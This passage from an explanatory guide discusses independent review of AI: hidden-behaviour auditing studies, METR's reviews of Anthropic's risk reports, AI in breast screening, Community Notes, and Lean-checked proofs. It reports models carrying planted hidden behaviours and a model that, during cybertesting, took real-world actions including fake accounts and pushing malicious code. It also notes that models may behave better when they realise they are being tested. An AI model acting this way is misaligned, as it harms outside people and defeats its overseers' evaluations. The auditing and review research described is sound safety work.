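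One blue team and five models are too few to estimate how often such a team would fail. The red team was also trying to deceive the blue team, which made the task harder than finding most accidental faults. A second blue team working separately would have helped explain why the first one cleared Cedar. If the second team had also cleared it, that would suggest the methods were at fault, whereas catching it would suggest the problem was the first team's choices.

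### Investigators who miss different faults

Human audits are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the investigator. The researchers prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The results are not direct evidence of how people work together, but they show how much two investigators can gain from using different tools.

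The agent found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%. Some tools made the agent less successful. In one condition, it could also read summaries of 50 conversations that another auditing program had already held with the model. Its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but the change varied widely between behaviours.

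| Hidden behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with the summaries as well |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| An animal-welfare behaviour | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The second row is surprising because the agent could still hold its own conversations. The summaries may have drawn its attention to what the other program had looked for, much as an AI-written review led professional code reviewers to search more narrowly.

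Suppose an organisation runs two separate investigations whose misses are unrelated. If both use conversation alone, at least one will notice the deference to users about 46% of the time. If one also has the summaries, that figure rises to about 74%, while the chance of finding the animal-welfare behaviour falls only from nearly 100% to 97%. The contrast is unusually clear for these two behaviours, so the average gain would be smaller, but a manager with two audit teams still has some reason to give them different starting material.

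Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal the right evidence without helping the investigator. The agent sometimes underused a tool, could not tell a real sign from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The blue team's distrust of its probes is a human example of the second problem. However, AuditBench did not penalize false alarms, because the agent could submit ten guesses and one correct guess counted as success.

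### Two investigations of one incident

Separate teams also investigate faults that nobody planted. In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and the institute each analysed the incident and published their findings together in October.

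Both investigators found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were being tested. A joint report might have settled on one explanation or blurred the difference. Separate reports make it clear that the question is open, which is useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the newer models. However, the investigators are not equally disinterested, since one built the model and the other ran the test that went wrong.

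Preparing for an outside check can expose errors before the outsiders give any opinion. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by using AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The original error was in choosing which transcripts to search, so reviewers would not have noticed it however carefully they read the selected ones.

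### A second judgment on Anthropic's risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's conclusions about its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

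In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the alignment training or the safeguards, which had not persuaded them. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

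A tally of verdicts would count this as two votes for "low risk". The reasons matter more than the tally because they lead to different predictions. If the next model is much more capable, METR's main reason for reassurance no longer applies, while Anthropic's arguments about training and safeguards would still hold if they were sound. The same problem arises when two members of a team checking an AI's analysis approve a claim on different grounds. The hydrologist may accept the flood figure because she trusts the data, and the engineer because the reservoir is half empty this year, so they will no longer agree once the reservoir fills.

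METR's judgment was only partly independent of Anthropic's. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they probably also missed anything Anthropic had failed to notice or record. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. After hearing from Anthropic, METR changed some wording and details but none of its conclusions.

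METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and covers the risks from AI that does AI research. METR had much more access for this review and used extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. The two reviews cover different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed METR's judgment.

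Reviewers and the people they review often revise their work in response to each other. Anthropic, for example, shared drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such exchanges can improve a report, but they make it harder to know what each side would have concluded alone. In a later review, from May 2026, METR published both its original assessment and one updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and explained the differences, so readers can still see its first opinion.

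## Panels and communities that check AI in daily use

Auditors examine a model for a few days or weeks, but breast-screening programmes, the social network X and mathematicians judge AI output continually. These groups differ in what people see before they give an opinion. Screening readers usually study the X-rays first, and only a panel that discusses doubtful cases learns what the AI found. Volunteers on X start from a finished note that an AI has written. Mathematicians who receive a computer-checked proof know that a program has already accepted every step.

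### Two readers and a panel

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, describe what happens next:

1. Two trained readers examine the images, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.
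2. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a pair of readers settles it together. Some centres also arbitrate the cases that both readers want to recall.
3. Women who are recalled have further tests. The others wait for their next invitation.
4. If a woman develops symptoms and doctors find a cancer before her next screening, they call it an interval cancer.

Breast cancer screening in Germany uses a consensus meeting of the two people who read each mammogram and a programme director. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), an AI also read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. The two human readers did not see its results while reading. Either of them or the AI could send a case to the meeting, where everyone could see what the AI had marked.

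Lehnen and colleagues give totals for the people and for the AI. Subtracting one from the other shows how the panel treated cases from each source.

| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled by the panel | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or both readers, but not the AI | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 |
| Only the AI | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 |
| At least one reader and the AI | 362 | 275 (76%) | 92 |

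The 13 cancers in the first row include one for which the AI had marked the wrong breast. About 1.2% of the cases in each of the first two rows proved to be cancer, but the panel recalled cases that came from people at more than twice the rate of cases that came from the AI.

The make-up of the panel may explain this just as well as distrust of the AI. When a reader flagged the case, at least one of the three people in the meeting already thinks it is suspicious and can argue for a recall, but when only the AI flagged it, two of the three have already judged it normal.

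The AI and the readers also tended to miss different cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a type that usually grows slowly, while four of the 13 that the AI missed were of an aggressive type called triple-negative. A programme that replaced one reader with the AI would have found all ten extra cancers that the AI flagged but missed four or five others.

### What the panels dismissed

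Karin Dembrower and colleagues found a wider gap in a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, panels recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the radiologist group. For invasive cancers alone, the figures were 13% and about 3% (Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*).

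We can't tell from these figures whether the panels dismissed too many of the AI's cases, because only recalled women had further tests. Out of 1,000 cases that only the AI flagged, a panel would recall 46 and find about ten cancers. If the 954 dismissed cases contained one more cancer, the panel sorted the cases very well, but if they contained 20 more, it missed two thirds of the cancers. Dembrower and colleagues add that the AI may respond to signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, so a low recall rate doesn't necessarily mean that the panels mistrusted it.

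The same gap affects *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), a study in Aberdeen. Two readers, with arbitration where necessary, first reached their normal decision on 10,889 women without seeing the AI's result. In 1,345 cases the AI flagged a woman for recall whom the readers had cleared, and two or three people then looked again. They recalled 55 of these women (4.1%) and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, so in those cases the AI's flag led reviewers to reverse a panel's earlier decision.

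The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the 1,345 cases and recalled fewer than 1% of those. They recalled 17% of the cases on which they spent one to two minutes. A quick decision could still be careful, because in more than half of the dismissed cases an earlier mammogram showed that the area had not changed, which a reader can see at a glance. But three of the 11 cancers were among the cases that took 30 seconds or less, so a rule letting reviewers skip cases that looked easy would have missed them. The researchers don't yet know how many interval cancers the dismissed cases contained.

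Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from two London centres, with more than three years of follow-up on the women, so they could count the cancers that panels dismissed. They replaced the second reader's decision with an AI's and had 22 readers arbitrate the cases that needed it. The procedure resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, except that the arbiters worked in pairs and saw the AI's marks.

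The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the interval cancers and 34% of those found at the next screening. After arbitration, only about 9% and 8% were still marked for recall, little better than the 6% and 5.5% that two human readers and a panel achieved.

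Some of these dismissals were reasonable given what the pairs could see. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 24, it had marked a cancer but also marked other places or missed a second cancer. In the remaining 36, its mark was in the wrong place, so the arbiters were right to reject that evidence even though the woman had cancer. Some next-round cancers may also have been impossible to recognise three years earlier.

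The panels' arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. Among the 44,879 women without cancer, it raised the share correctly not recalled from 88.2% to 96.8%. But it reduced the number of cancers marked for recall by about 117. Roughly 33 healthy women were spared for each cancer dropped from recall, and a health service has to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

Arbitration rules also affect workload. Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that the effect of using an AI as an independent reader ranged from a 20% fall in recalls to a 90% rise, depending partly on how programmes settled disagreements.

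The arbiters in London knew that no patient depended on their decisions, which may have changed how they judged. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared readings of the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists had flagged 34% of the mammograms during real screening, where cancer was rare, while radiologists in the study, where it was common, flagged 59%. Warren's cases came from a representative group of women, so the effect should be smaller there, but it is still a reason to prefer records from working clinics when they include follow-up.

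### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on overall results comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up, so its results include cancers that screening missed as well as those it found.

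| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first difference was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not, since the true change could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its goal of showing that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in reading workload.

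In the MASAI trial, the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, and it also marked suspicious areas for the readers. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, so the trial does not isolate the panel's effect. Unlike the readers in Germany and Aberdeen, those in MASAI saw the AI's marks as they worked, which shows that a system can work well when readers see the AI's opinion early. To learn whether the order matters, researchers would have to randomly assign some readers to see the marks only after recording their own decision.

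### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes lets volunteers on X add corrections or missing context to other users' posts. Volunteers write notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. In 2025, X began letting AI accounts write notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out the division of labour, in which both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them.

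X does not count votes in the ordinary way. As Mohammadi et al. (2026) explain, its program places each rater on a spectrum of opinion according to how they have rated in the past, and a note needs support from both sides. In simplified form, the program tries to explain each rating as

rating = note's score + (rater's position × note's slant)

Suppose ten raters vote on two notes, with "helpful" counting as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Eight raters have the position −1 and two have the position +1. Each note gets eight helpful votes.

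| | Helpful votes at −1 | Helpful votes at +1 | Slant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The formula attributes Note A's popularity mostly to its slant. Given a score of 0.5 for the note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from one side and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the other, which matches the actual ratings. Note B has nearly equal support on both sides, so the formula attributes little of that support to slant and gives the note a higher score. A majority vote would treat the two notes alike. If X required a score of 0.7 for display, it would show only Note B.

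The real program also adjusts for raters who are generous to everyone, and it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. If that pull had the same effect as adding ten ratings of zero, a note that would otherwise score 0.6 would get 0.41 after 22 ratings and 0.50 after 51.

In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes their AI wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same set of X posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes to the public. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had reported it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 16% of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13% of the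 time.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) seems to contradict the first of these results. It covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026 and finds that X showed 18% of them, more than double the rate for human notes. But R Street compared AI and human notes on every kind of post, while Li and Bakker compared them only on posts that their AI had written about. X also showed 18% of the human notes on those posts, so much of the AI accounts' apparent lead probably comes from writing notes on posts that many users had already reported.

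Neither study measured whether the notes were true. Raters who disliked a note could give a reason, and they chose "incorrect" about equally often for AI and human notes. They were more likely to say that an AI note was not needed, often because it had corrected a joke. Raters stopped some clear errors. For example, they voted against showing an AI note, found by the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), which said that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was serving his second term when the note was written. Such examples show that the check can work, but measuring how often it works would require checking the accuracy of a random sample of AI notes, both shown and unshown.

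AI accounts soon wrote a large share of the notes the public saw. The news site Indicator put their share of helpful notes at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January. In the first three weeks of May 2026, Indicator reported, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes. By October, the six dominant accounts belonged to X itself, according to DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). If those six accounts have similar designs, they may make similar mistakes, and raters will less often see a competing note from someone who examined the evidence independently.

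People can rate only so many notes, so X limits how many AI writers may submit. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, explain that a writer's quota depends on how often its earlier notes succeeded with raters. This saves raters' time, but it also rewards AI systems for writing what raters approve of. If raters who usually disagree share a mistaken belief, a wrong note that agrees with it will do better than a correct one.

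Requiring opponents to agree can also block a true correction that one side will not accept. The watchdog NewsGuard looked at posts with false claims about the US elections of November 2026 and found notes on 13 of them, leaving 93.1% without one (EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026)). The count does not show why. Perhaps nobody wrote a note, or the note came too late to collect ratings, or people on one side voted it down. In the last case, as with the WeAudit reports that a majority could not understand, more raters of the same kind would not help.

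### Proofs that a program has checked

In mathematics, part of the checking no longer depends on people agreeing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard certain calculations are. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

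VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. The theorem implies that there are none for the permanent, meaning that for an *n* × *n* table, no polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, limits the number of additions and multiplications it takes.

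Referees traditionally check a proof by reading it line by line, and they have to agree that each step follows. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel mechanically accepts or rejects each step, so a referee's fatigue or trust in a famous colleague can't affect the result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), which covers an earlier set of OpenAI proofs, points out that readers now have to trust the kernel instead of the AI model, and that a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters.

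The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given, so it cannot check whether that statement is the intended one. Suppose the formal definition of VP mistakenly allowed at most *n*² operations instead of any polynomial number. An AI might then prove that the permanent needs more than *n*² operations, and Lean would rightly accept the proof. The result would be far weaker than VP ≠ VNP but would carry the same name. Mistakes that make a theorem false are less dangerous, because it will then have no valid proof. Reviewers should therefore look hardest for mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

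An author can also hide an assumption in the formal text by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The rest may then follow trivially. Vozpopuli describes a release whose authors used a tool called Comparator to guard against both problems. Comparator checked that the theorem matched a short specification that people had reviewed and that the proof relied only on Lean's standard axioms. Mathematicians then need to review only one short file instead of hundreds of pages.

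Several people can still all misread a short file, especially if each reads the AI's version first. As a precaution, two mathematicians could write the formal statement separately before seeing the AI's, then use Lean to prove that the versions are equivalent. If they cannot, they have something to discuss. This serves the same purpose as the hydrologist's note of the worst flood she would expect, but here a program can check whether the answers match. This method would not catch an error in a shared library of definitions.

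A correct proof that nobody understands may also be of limited use to other mathematicians. *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher's blog post, distinguishes between making sure a statement is true and giving insight into why, and says there are probably not enough people to study all the proofs AI now produces. People still have to work together to provide that insight. Public releases are a poor guide to how often the whole process goes wrong, because a company has little reason to publish a formal proof of the wrong statement once it has noticed the mistake.

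Few of the reviewers in this field guide would find the dam analysis so convenient. Lean could confirm a calculation in the flood chapter, but it would accept cubic feet in place of cubic metres if the formal statement assumed them.

### A law that requires two people

The European Union's AI Act requires two human checks for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. Under the Act's definition, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance, by comparing them with a database. An example would be a camera that compares faces at a stadium gate with photographs of banned visitors. Under Article 14(5), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary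 competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those areas can still lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

It is also not yet in force. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but a July amendment moved the duties for this group of systems to 2 December 2027 (*Article 113*). The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them later, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

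How much the second check adds will depend on what "separately" means in practice. *Recital 73*, which explains the purpose of the rule, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Neither the rule nor the recital requires the second person to check without knowing the first person's answer.

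Suppose each of two guards would wrongly confirm one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 4% of the false matches. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, because they see the same blurred picture and the same high score from the AI, both will confirm 12%. If the second guard copies the first, both will confirm 20%, the same as with one guard. Studies of pairs in the laboratory and nurses in hospitals have shown that a second check can easily lose its value in this way.

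Because both guards must agree, either can also block a correct match. If each wrongly rejects one correct match in ten, independently of the other, the pair will reject 19% of correct matches. The EU has accepted more missed matches in return for fewer false ones. Screening programmes initially accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases, since one suspicious reader is enough to send a case to the panel.

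A log with two names and two times would show that two people pressed a button, but not how many false matches they let through, because a visitor the guards wrongly turned away might have no way to prove it. The operator could make the log more useful by also recording whether the second guard could see the first guard's answer.
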